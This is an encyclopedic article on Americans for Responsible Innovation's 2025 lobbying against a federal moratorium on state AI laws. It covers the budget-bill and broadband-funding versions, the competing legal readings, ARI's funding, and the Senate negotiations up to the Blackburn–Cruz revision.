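# Americans for Responsible Innovation's 2025 campaign against federal preemption of state AI laws

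## Americans for Responsible Innovation and the dispute over who regulates AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that lobbies the US Congress on artificial intelligence. In 2025 it helped organise the opposition to two failed attempts by Republican leaders to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The first was a moratorium inside the budget bill that President Donald Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". It would have barred states and cities from enforcing AI regulations for ten years, reduced to five in a later draft. The second relied on the annual defense bill.

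Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, and states have passed laws of their own. *AI Regulation and Federalism* (Gundani, 2025) cites, among other examples, a Colorado law enacted in May 2024 that requires risk assessments for AI in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing, and a Tennessee law that protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) counts more than 1,000 AI bills across the country in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. Most such bills die, so the number is a better measure of legislators' interest than of the rules companies face.

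### Preemption, with and without a replacement

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can leave courts to decide which state laws conflict with a statute, or it can write the prohibition into the statute itself. The moratorium took the second approach, called express preemption.

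When Congress preempts state laws, it usually replaces them with federal rules, as it did when it created national food-labelling standards in 1990. The moratorium came with no federal AI rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* says it would have "virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation and replaced it with nothing". Fraud and civil rights statutes that apply to everyone, rather than to AI specifically, would have stayed in force.

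Congress had not really preempted state rules without replacing them before, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a critical investigation from June 2025. Frazier and Thierer disagree, citing two laws from the early internet era. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 struck down state rules that kept companies out of the telephone business, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from taxing internet access. They argue that Congress did not substitute a new regime in either case. The telephone example is weak, since the Federal Communications Commission went on regulating the same companies. The tax example is better, but it concerns one narrow kind of state action. Both sides also cite the trucking law of 1994. Obsolete offers it as a case of replacement, but it fits Frazier and Thierer's argument better, because it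 mainly stopped states from regulating truckers' business. Congress has therefore removed state rules without replacing them before, but on a much smaller scale than a ban covering a whole technology in every area where states legislate.

### Why supporters used bills that had to pass

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, but a stand-alone preemption bill would have needed 60 votes to end a filibuster, the practice of blocking a vote by prolonging debate.

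Budget reconciliation, a procedure for bills that change federal spending, revenue or the debt limit, caps debate, so these bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority. Both parties therefore try to put their priorities into them, and the Byrd rule limits what they can include. The rule, permanent since 1990, lets a senator object to a provision as "extraneous" to the budget under any of six tests. Frazier and Thierer thought the moratorium was most vulnerable under two of them, which exclude provisions that have no budgetary effect and provisions whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to some other aim. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises the presiding officer on whether the objection holds. If it does, supporters need 60 votes to keep the provision. A ban on enforcing state laws has no obvious effect on the federal budget, so the Senate version made it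 a condition of new federal broadband money.

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy for the year, offers a different advantage. It still needs 60 votes in the Senate, but Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and few members want to be responsible for ending that streak. Party leaders and committee negotiators settle much of the final text among themselves, and members then vote on the whole bill.

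In both cases, a member who supports the main bill but dislikes the attachment has to accept the attachment or vote against the main bill. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who lobbied against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told Obsolete that a lone Republican holdout on the budget bill would face "unbelievable pressure" from the president and the party. But the pressure to pass the main bill can also lead leaders to drop an attachment, because they want the main bill more and dropping the attachment is easy once it starts losing votes.

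### Where the moratorium came from

Obsolete traces the idea to Adam Thierer, the co-author of the explainer above and an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that Google and Amazon help fund. In a May 2024 blog post, Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI rules. The later explainer relies heavily on the example of the 1990s, when it argues the internet flourished because Congress "chose not to preemptively solve every hypothetical concern".

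In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force also raised the idea of preemption, but paired it with a strong federal standard. Its co-chair, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, told a technology conference in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing". By that summer he was one of the main House supporters of a provision to preempt state AI laws without setting a federal standard.

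What happened in between was a White House request for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, which companies treated as an invitation to list their wishes. Obsolete went through the submissions, and they differ more than the later fight would suggest:

- OpenAI wanted preemption together with a national framework that would be "purely voluntary".
- Google wanted preemption and a unified national framework for frontier models, meaning the most capable AI systems.
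- Meta asked Congress to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda".
- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm often known as a16z, wanted a federal law overriding state restrictions on model development.
- TechNet, a trade association, suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted".

TechNet's request came closest to what Congress took up, but it was narrower in its subject and in aiming for a federal standard. Amazon complained about differing state rules but did not explicitly ask for preemption. Microsoft and Anthropic did not raise preemption, although Anthropic belongs to TechNet.

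Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, asked witnesses about a moratorium at a hearing on 8 May 2025. He later promised to put a ten-year version into his own bill. On 14 May, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a moratorium as part of the budget bill.

It is less clear who pushed the provision that far. Two people working on the side of the moratorium's opponents, both speaking anonymously, gave somewhat different accounts. A technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the provision was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, while the biggest companies held back for fear of looking greedy. A political consultant described a coordinated effort by companies already facing state bills to make legislators elsewhere hesitate.

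Supporters of preemption such as the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association publicly argued for consistent rules, as Gundani recounts. Supporters usually called the alternative a "patchwork" of differing state laws that a company must follow all at once. Frazier and Thierer cited pending bills in New York and Illinois, each with its own reporting and audit requirements, and expected the costs to add up quickly for small labs and startups. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a patchwork "would probably be a real mess". Cruz's committee presented the measure as part of a race with China. Preemption also had some Democratic support. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado backed a moratorium even though his state had passed one of the most prominent state AI laws.

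### ARI's people and money

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded ARI in late 2023. Carson is its president and Gastfriend its executive director. Gastfriend had been running a telehealth company for addiction treatment, and ARI said in an early job advertisement that it aimed to "become one of the major players influencing AI policy" (Matsakis, 2023, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*).

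Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) listed two in-house lobbyists, both former Senate staffers, in a lobbying disclosure for the third quarter of 2024. Satya Thallam, a senior adviser, had been a senior counselor at the White House budget office and chief economist of the Senate's homeland security committee. Douglass Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and chief counsel to Senator Joe Manchin.

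ARI does not oppose preemption as such. In a June 2025 statement, Carson said there was room to debate preempting "a targeted set of state AI laws" if a federal framework came with it (MacKenzie, *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*).

ARI is a 501(c)(4), the US tax category for "social welfare" organisations, which can lobby far more freely than charities and need not disclose their donors. *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, ARI's description of itself, nevertheless lists supporters "including" Coefficient Giving (the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy), the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action, and individuals such as Carson and Gastfriend themselves. It gives no amounts, and the word "including" means ARI may have other donors.

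In October 2023 Gastfriend told Matsakis that he was paying for the whole project. ARI's revenue rose from about $502,000 that year to $5.2 million in 2024, according to the tax data in Lucido Data's *AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION LTD*. It spent $2,592,128 in 2024, according to Siviq, another site that republishes nonprofits' tax returns. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3 million over two years. Kindora lists $2,948,728 going to ARI from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund in fiscal year 2025, which may be the same money.

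ARI has a linked nonprofit, the Center for Responsible Innovation, which does policy research and education. Open Philanthropy recommended a separate $3 million over two years for the center. The center's 2024 revenue was $4,631,047, according to Siviq. ARI's 2024 return shows that it owed the center $110,283. These records don't show what share of ARI's 2025 budget came from Coefficient Giving.

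ARI reported $230,000 in federal lobbying expenses for the third quarter of 2024. By 2026 its total since April 2024 had reached $2.81 million, according to Legis1, a political data service. Legis1 also lists fees of $600,000, $240,000 and $140,000 to three outside firms. ARI added a fourth firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, in January 2026. ARI lobbied on the 2025 budget bill, but also on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, and on several spending bills. Federal disclosures do not split the money by bill, so the cost of the preemption campaign is unknown.

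These sums are small by the industry's standards. Eight of the largest technology, AI and social media companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Issue One, a political reform group. Those companies lobby on other issues too, but Public Citizen, a consumer group that also opposed preemption, looked only at AI lobbying in 2025 and found that 91 of the top 100 entities were corporations or their trade associations.

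### The argument over ARI's donors

Critics of ARI and similar groups say that a few rich donors have built a network that exaggerates the dangers of AI, and that the resulting rules would benefit a favoured company. The charge is older than the preemption fight. In 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The article warned that focusing on an AI apocalypse could draw attention away from other concerns and help AI companies with ties to the network.

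That October, Matsakis also associated ARI with effective altruism, writing that most of the new AI policy groups in Washington had links to the movement. Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good, and had come to treat AI catastrophe as a top priority. Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruism student group at Harvard.

By 2025 David Sacks, Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was making the charge too. He attributed public distrust of AI to a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* quotes the heads of Leading the Future, an industry-funded political committee, describing a "vast force" trying to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation.

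ARI has responded publicly that it takes no money from for-profit corporations or foreign entities and that its donors do not run it. One of its ten stated principles is "avoiding regulatory capture", meaning the bending of rules to suit the companies they govern. It also says it works on present harms and national security as well as emerging risks.

The critics are right about the funding link. Open Philanthropy classed its ARI grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", on which it had spent more than $330 million by October 2023. ARI's ban on corporate money does not cover a philanthropist who has invested in an AI company. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted when reporting the claim that safety rules will favour the company. Carson also helps lead Public First Action, a separate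 nonprofit that received $20 million from Anthropic in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That gift came after both of the 2025 fights and went to a different organisation, so it is not evidence that Anthropic paid for ARI's campaign, but it does make ARI's independence from the company harder to take on trust.

But if the capture theory were right and state AI laws shielded large companies from competition, those companies should have defended the laws. Instead, OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked Washington to override them. Anthropic is the exception, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". One could still suspect that strict rules would suit Anthropic better than its rivals. Frazier and Thierer's point about small labs gives this some support, since fixed compliance costs burden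 the smallest firms most. But Anthropic would have had to obey the same laws, and it has said that good governance means more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

Whether ARI exaggerates the risks depends on facts about AI, not on who funds the group. Donor money also doesn't explain the breadth of the opposition to preemption in 2025, which included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. The attorneys general were worried about deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and phone scams, which are not existential risks.

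Secrecy about funding is also common on the other side. Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future that campaigns for federal rather than state rules, does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Its campaign for a uniform national policy cost $10 million, according to a CNBC report quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that defended the moratorium, does not name its funders either. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Carson's Public First Action for keeping most of its donors anonymous while calling for AI companies to be more open. ARI is more forthcoming, since it publishes at least some donors' names, but the amount each donor gave can be found only in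 the donors' own disclosures.

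## ARI's case against the moratorium and the replies to it

ARI set out its legal case in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a white paper dated 6 June 2025, the day after Senate Republicans released their version of the moratorium. Haykel, a senior policy analyst at ARI, assessed how likely the moratorium was to void each of 16 state laws, and concluded that it was "overbroad in scope" and that Congress was offering nothing to replace the laws the moratorium would remove. ARI's press releases added that voters wanted the safeguards the states had passed.

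### What the ban covered

The House text, which AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces, barred states and their cities and counties from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" three technologies "entered into interstate commerce":

- An AI model is a software component that implements AI and uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs.
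- An AI system is any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs wholly or partly on AI.
- An automated decision system is any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making".

The definition of automated decision systems is very wide because it includes statistical modelling and data analytics, which need not involve AI. An old-fashioned credit-scoring formula would fit it.

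States could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to promote AI, for instance by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits. A second condition ruled out substantive requirements on AI, including rules on design, documentation and civil liability, unless they came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated AI like other systems with "comparable functions". Any fees had to be reasonable, based on cost and equal for AI and other systems.

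The House text also exempted any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. House leaders added this exemption shortly before the floor vote, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Senate version, reprinted in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), left out the criminal exemption. It also loosened the language on general laws by dropping the "comparable functions" test and by giving "a body of common law" as an example.

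General laws, such as fraud statutes, were less certain to stay in force under the moratorium than its supporters said. Both texts use "and" to join the conditions for exemption, which cover a law's purpose, requirements and fees, so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them. A fraud statute would fail because its main purpose is not to help AI. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, also found no support in the House text for the claim that general laws were exempt. Frazier and Thierer treated the conditions as separate exceptions, which is probably what the drafters meant, and a court might have decided that a fraud statute does not "regulate" AI. Haykel, too, read the conditions as separate exceptions, so ARI did not use one of the better arguments available to it.

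### Sixteen state laws

Haykel grouped the laws into five policy areas and rated six as likely to be voided, eight as possible and two as unlikely.

| Policy area | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Illinois HB 3773 (AI in employment); Utah SB 149 (AI disclosure) | Texas HB 4 (data privacy) | |
| Government use of AI | | Maine LD 1585 (facial recognition) | California SB 896; New Hampshire HB 1688 |
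| Children's online safety | | New York SB 7694A; Connecticut SB 3; Utah SB 194 | |
| Transparency and accountability | Colorado SB 24-205; Illinois HB 2557 (video interviews); California SB 942 (labelling AI content) | | |
| Harms from generative AI | California AB 2013 (training data) | Wisconsin AB 664 (political ads); Virginia HB 2124 (synthetic content); Tennessee SB 2096 (voice and likeness) | |

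The Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205, is the easiest law to classify. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it also required impact assessments and risk management policies. Haykel thought the moratorium would likely preempt it because it created a civil liability scheme for AI developers. Frazier and Thierer, on the other side of the debate, also expected the moratorium to cover laws that impose civil liability specifically on AI.

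The Colorado act never took effect. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) sued to block it, and the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it in the meantime. On 14 May 2026 Governor Polis signed a narrower replacement, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments, and instead requires companies to tell people when an automated tool will materially influence a decision such as one about a job or a loan. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and must offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

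*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reported that, as of 20 November 2026, Colorado's replacement law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado therefore removed, without help from Congress, much of what business had objected to. But business is still unhappy. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations.

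Texas's HB 4 is harder to classify. It is a general privacy law that lets people see, correct and delete the data companies hold about them. It also lets them opt out of "profiling", meaning solely automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person, when the result is used in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Haykel reasoned that if a court saw this opt-out as regulating an automated decision system, HB 4 "would presumably be voided".

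That probably overstates the danger to the law as a whole. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had every reason to stress the damage, but in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* she expected the ban to block only the parts of privacy laws that apply to AI systems. An IAPP analysis reached the same conclusion, provided that courts could separate those parts from the rest. Even this narrower loss would have affected many people, since Cantwell lists 17 states with a profiling opt-out.

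Frazier and Thierer answered that states could protect such rules by writing them in technology-neutral terms. They suggested that, instead of passing a law on AI discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its anti-discrimination law for all automated decision-making systems used in lending. But automated decision systems were one of the three technologies named in the ban, so it could have blocked a rule confined to them even if the rule was neutral about AI. The example therefore supports ARI's argument more than theirs.

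California's SB 896 sets rules for state agencies' use of generative AI and requires yearly analyses of the threats the technology poses to critical infrastructure. Haykel thought the law would probably survive because it does not seem to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce. Haykel said the same of New Hampshire's law, which forbids state agencies to use AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public. Cantwell disagreed about New Hampshire, arguing that the moratorium would cover rules on how states buy and use commercially available AI. Her reading seems better, since agencies often get their software from companies in other states. Haykel had rated preemption of Maine's facial recognition law as possible, partly because that law restricts agreements with outside suppliers. ARI may therefore have understated the risk to laws on government use of AI.

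### How much weight the ratings can bear

Haykel calls the 16 laws a sample but gives no rule for choosing them, so readers can't use the 14 out of 16 figure to estimate what share of all state AI laws was at risk. The ratings are also the judgement of an analyst whose employer was lobbying against the provision, and they don't include probabilities.

Many of them depend on how a court would read "otherwise regulating", which neither chamber's text defined. Courts often presume that Congress does not mean to displace state law unless it says so clearly. Frazier and Thierer thought this presumption might lead courts to read the phrase narrowly, so that it covers only laws directly about AI, but they added that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies to express preemption. Haykel also considered a narrow reading but thought it conflicted with the plain meaning of the words. Wisconsin's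 law on political ads requires labels on what AI produces, and a court might not count that as regulating AI itself.

It was unclear which state laws the exemption for generally applicable laws would have protected. The Institute for Law & AI found no case law that would help much in interpreting the phrase for AI preemption, and thought courts would probably disagree about its meaning. A later draft added that such laws must not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) expected this addition to produce more litigation.

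This uncertainty matters most for ARI's claim that the ban would reach beyond AI to social media and data privacy. The white paper rates every law of that kind only "possible", and Haykel concedes that the three laws on children's online safety do not appear to be intended targets. The paper makes a strong case that the moratorium would have voided laws aimed at AI, but that was the moratorium's purpose. For the other laws, it establishes only a serious legal risk.

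Public Citizen counted over 200 state laws that the ban would probably preempt, Obsolete reported. They ranged from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Public Citizen's *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium* presents the losses as certain. For example, it calls Tennessee's ELVIS Act "voided", where Haykel wrote "possibly". The count is better understood as the number of laws that companies could have challenged, not the number they would have defeated.

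### Whether there would have been a gap

Haykel warned that the moratorium would create a "regulatory vacuum". Frazier and Thierer replied that consumer protection, civil rights and product defect laws already cover many of the harms people fear from AI. They quoted Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission under President Joe Biden, as saying that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Federal agencies would have kept their powers, and Congress could have passed AI rules at any time.

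"Vacuum" is too strong a word, since an employer that uses AI to discriminate breaks civil rights law whether or not its state has an AI statute. But general laws mostly work after someone has been harmed, and they are a poor substitute for rules that require disclosure beforehand. An ordinary fraud statute doesn't require businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with generative AI, as Utah does in some circumstances, or require developers to publish information about their training data, as California does.

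Supporters also said a pause would give Congress time to write national rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) made this point in a letter to Senate leaders, co-signed by many local chambers and trade associations. Alliance for the Future (2025), which campaigned for the moratorium, promised "breathing room". But the moratorium set no deadline for federal rules, and companies would have had less reason to want them once the state laws were paused. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, told Obsolete that businesses had warned of a patchwork before California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that six years later Congress had still not passed a national one.

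### The polls

In the ARI press release *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*, MacKenzie cited two surveys. In the first, from Common Sense, 81 percent of voters agreed that AI is exciting but brings risks, and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

The 81 percent result is weak evidence of what voters would think after hearing both sides. The poll question was loaded because it bundled several claims into one statement, described the policy in its opponents' terms and left out the case for a single national rule. The sponsor, Common Sense Media, was also an ally of ARI. Its *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) lists both groups among the coordinators of the same petition against the moratorium.

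The second survey came from the Pew Research Center, which had no part in the campaign. Three times as many US adults worried the government would not go far enough in regulating AI as worried it would go too far. This supports ARI's claim that people want safeguards, but the question was about the US government. Someone who wants strict federal rules and no state rules could have given the same answer.

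### The patchwork argument

The moratorium supporters' main evidence was that more than 1,000 AI bills had been counted. The Chamber argued that state AI laws would affect even people in states without them, because companies would design one national product to comply with those laws. It expected small firms to suffer most, and cited its own research in which 25 percent of small business owners said legal or compliance worries kept them from using AI tools. That figure covers legal worries of every kind, so it does not show how many owners were put off by differences between state laws.

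Obsolete's reporter asked supporters of the moratorium to name state AI laws that contradict each other, so that obeying one means breaking another. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI. When the reporter objected that inconsistent laws do not necessarily contradict each other, Chilson gave no example of a contradiction. Obsolete also examined an apparent conflict between Colorado's 2024 act, which required employers to keep hiring data as proof that they had not discriminated, and California's law, which lets people have their data deleted. California's law, however, allows companies to keep data when another law requires it.

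Supporters lost that exchange, but their argument does not need a contradiction. Obsolete noted that companies typically follow the strictest rules that apply to them, and this is just what the Chamber was complaining about. Laws that merely differ can also be costly. Zweifel-Keegan's comparison of the automated-decision rules due to start in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027 gives a good idea of how:

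- California's rules cover tools that replace human decision-making. Colorado's also cover tools that only assist a person, if they materially influence the outcome.
- California requires a detailed notice before use. Colorado accepts a brief public notice at first and requires the details after an unfavourable decision.
- California exempts businesses below certain thresholds for revenue and data. Colorado has no exemption for small organisations and includes nonprofits.

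A company can comply with both states' laws, but it needs two sets of notices and two tests of what is covered. Colorado has no small-business exemption, so the supporters' worry about small firms has some basis.

The total burden depends on how many such laws exist. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, reports that states enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025, and that 26 of those 136 directly regulated AI companies. Of 276 AI-related laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, 33 contained rules specifically for developers or deployers, and they came from 12 states. The difference between 33 and Public Citizen's 200 is probably due largely to what each counted, since many state laws deal with deepfakes or government agencies and require little of AI companies. A count of laws is also an imperfect measure of burden, because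 one demanding law in California can affect nearly every large developer. By these counts, though, the problem is much smaller than "1,000 bills" suggests.

The moratorium's supporters also said that state rules would hold the United States back in competing with China. Obsolete answered that China regulates AI far more strictly than the United States and has still cut the American lead from years to months. This is a fair reply to the idea that regulation alone makes a country fall behind. It does less to answer the complaint about fragmentation, since a country can have strict rules that are the same everywhere.

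### The preemption ARI said it could accept

ARI granted much of this. Haykel wrote that preemption is "not necessarily harmful" and could in principle give developers consistent rules, spare startups high compliance costs and help American firms compete abroad. The white paper cites Frazier and Thierer for the point. ARI objected to voiding the state laws without a national framework that protected the public in similar ways.

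In a June statement quoted in MacKenzie, Carson said the moratorium failed both of his tests, a narrow scope and a federal framework. But he did not say which state laws ARI would give up or how strong the federal rules would have to be in return, so ARI could later have accepted or rejected a wide range of bills without contradicting itself.

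## The budget bill, May to July 2025

Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, added the moratorium to the budget bill just before his committee took it up on 13 May, according to Common Dreams' *140+ Groups Oppose House GOP's Sweeping Ban on State AI Regulation*. The committee approved the bill the next day, and the House passed it by a single vote on 22 May. The moratorium surprised people who follow the technology industry, but Fortune (2025) gave it "long odds" in the Senate because of that chamber's procedural rules.

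Opponents had about a week to react before the House voted. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that works on technology policy, organised a letter to House leaders on 19 May from more than 140 organisations, including Mozilla and the American Federation of Teachers. NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) lists ARI among the signers. The signers wrote that even a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm would be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". This was an overstatement, since federal law would still have applied to the company.

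Two days later, Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led a similar letter from 77 groups, according to Common Sense Media (2025). The 40 state attorneys general sent Congress their own letter that month, but the House passed the moratorium.

### State legislators and petitions

On 3 June, state legislators from all 50 states wrote to Congress asking it to drop the provision. ARI organised the letter with Encode, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The 260 signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one Independent. Brandon Guffey, a Republican representative from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, who leads the Democrats in South Dakota's Senate, signed first. Guffey was a good choice for an appeal to Republicans in Washington because Trump had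 praised him a month earlier for his work on the Take It Down Act.

The legislators argued that states can respond to new problems faster than Congress and that state laws can become models for federal ones. They also pointed to the "long absence of federal action" on privacy and social media. The country has more than 7,000 state legislators, so 260 signatures don't show what most of them thought. But the signers were evenly split between the parties, which made it harder for supporters of preemption to describe the opposition as a Democratic campaign.

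Around the same time, ARI, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen announced that they had gathered over 25,000 petitions in two weeks. The joint total later passed 60,000, according to Common Sense Media. Online petitions take little effort to sign, and there is no evidence that this one influenced any particular senator.

### The broadband condition

On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee released a text that replaced the House's outright ban with a condition on federal money, to satisfy the Byrd rule. Roll Call (2025) reported that the text added $500 million for AI infrastructure to BEAD, the federal internet access programme of about $42.5 billion, and required states to pause their AI rules to be eligible.

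According to Obsolete, many people in Washington, including Vice President JD Vance and Texas Republican senator John Cornyn, still expected the parliamentarian to reject the provision. She approved it on 21 June. "Shocking would be an understatement", a technology lobbyist opposed to the moratorium told Obsolete.

By then the two leaders of the Commerce Committee were arguing about how much money a state could lose. Cruz said the condition covered only the new $500 million. Cantwell said it held $42 billion "hostage" because it also applied to grants that states were already counting on. The federal government had committed those grants, but each state still needed approval for its spending plan, and the Commerce Department could cancel the commitment, or "de-obligate" the money.

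Cantwell was probably right about the text as it then stood. Two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI concluded in a 26 June memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), that a court would most likely, though not certainly, apply the condition to all $42.45 billion. The parliamentarian evidently saw a problem too. She reopened her review and asked for a rewrite, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposed the moratorium, called this "unusual but wonderful". On 27 June the parliamentarian approved the provision again, on the understanding that its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, as Senate Democrats announced.

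After the rewrite, a state could keep its existing grant by refusing the new money. If it accepted any of the new money and then broke the moratorium, it could still lose both. Cruz's office agreed with this reading, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Nationally, there was about $85 in existing grants for every new dollar on offer, so "only $500 million" understated what a state would be risking.

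Cantwell also argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could force states to take the new money by refusing to approve their spending plans unless they did. This claim was weaker than her original one because it depended on how Lutnick would use his powers. Cruz's office said she was "still wrong".

But if the offer really was voluntary, it would have done little to reduce the patchwork of state laws. California and New York could easily have turned down a share of $500 million and kept their AI laws. Poorer, more rural states would have found it harder to refuse. According to Obsolete, Montana's total BEAD funding equals 22 percent of its state budget, while New York's equals 0.3 percent. Many of the states most tempted by the offer were Republican-run and had few AI laws to pause. Weil, the law professor who had analysed the House text, pointed out that in many states a governor alone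 could accept the money and bind the state for years after leaving office.

### The search for four Republicans

The parliamentarian's approval meant the moratorium could pass with a simple majority. To remove it, opponents had to pass an amendment, which would take four Republican votes if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus supported it, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Three would have produced a 50–50 tie, and an amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it.

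Republican senators Hawley, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin were already among the "most ardent opponents", according to The Texas Tribune (2025). On 25 June Blackburn sent Majority Leader John Thune a letter setting out her opposition, and Hawley and Paul reportedly signed it too. Demand Progress sent the Senate a second coalition letter the same day.

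ARI held a virtual press conference for Republican state legislators on 26 June. MacKenzie's *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium* lists eight participants from Utah, South Carolina, Ohio, Tennessee, Wisconsin and Montana. Senators from Tennessee and Wisconsin were on the list of opponents. The speakers included Doug Fiefia, a Utah representative who had spent five years at Google. He called a decade "a lifetime in technology", Pluribus News reported.

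Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders came out against the provision the same day. On 27 June she and 16 other Republican governors, including Tennessee's Bill Lee, asked congressional leaders to remove it, while supporting the rest of the budget bill. Their letter was probably more useful to a hesitant Republican senator than anything from a progressive group, because it showed that one could oppose the moratorium without opposing Trump's main bill. The governors acted on their own. That day, Encode, Fairplay, Common Sense Media and the Young People's Alliance led another letter from children's and family groups, which ARI did not sign.

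The moratorium's supporters also campaigned. American Edge, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, said it was spending a seven-figure sum on cable and digital advertising. Its advertisements at the time featured American manufacturers who use AI, one of whom warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Obsolete cited a Financial Times report that a lobbyist working for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was pushing for the moratorium.

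### The Blackburn–Cruz revision

Over the weekend of 28 and 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt several kinds of state law. These included laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights of publicity, which let people control commercial uses of their name, image or voice. Blackburn said she was "pleased" that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", according to PYMNTS.

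The publicity exemption was meant to preserve the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's law against AI copies of musicians' voices. Nashville's country music industry had championed the act, which added protection against such copies to an older right-of-publicity law in March 2024.

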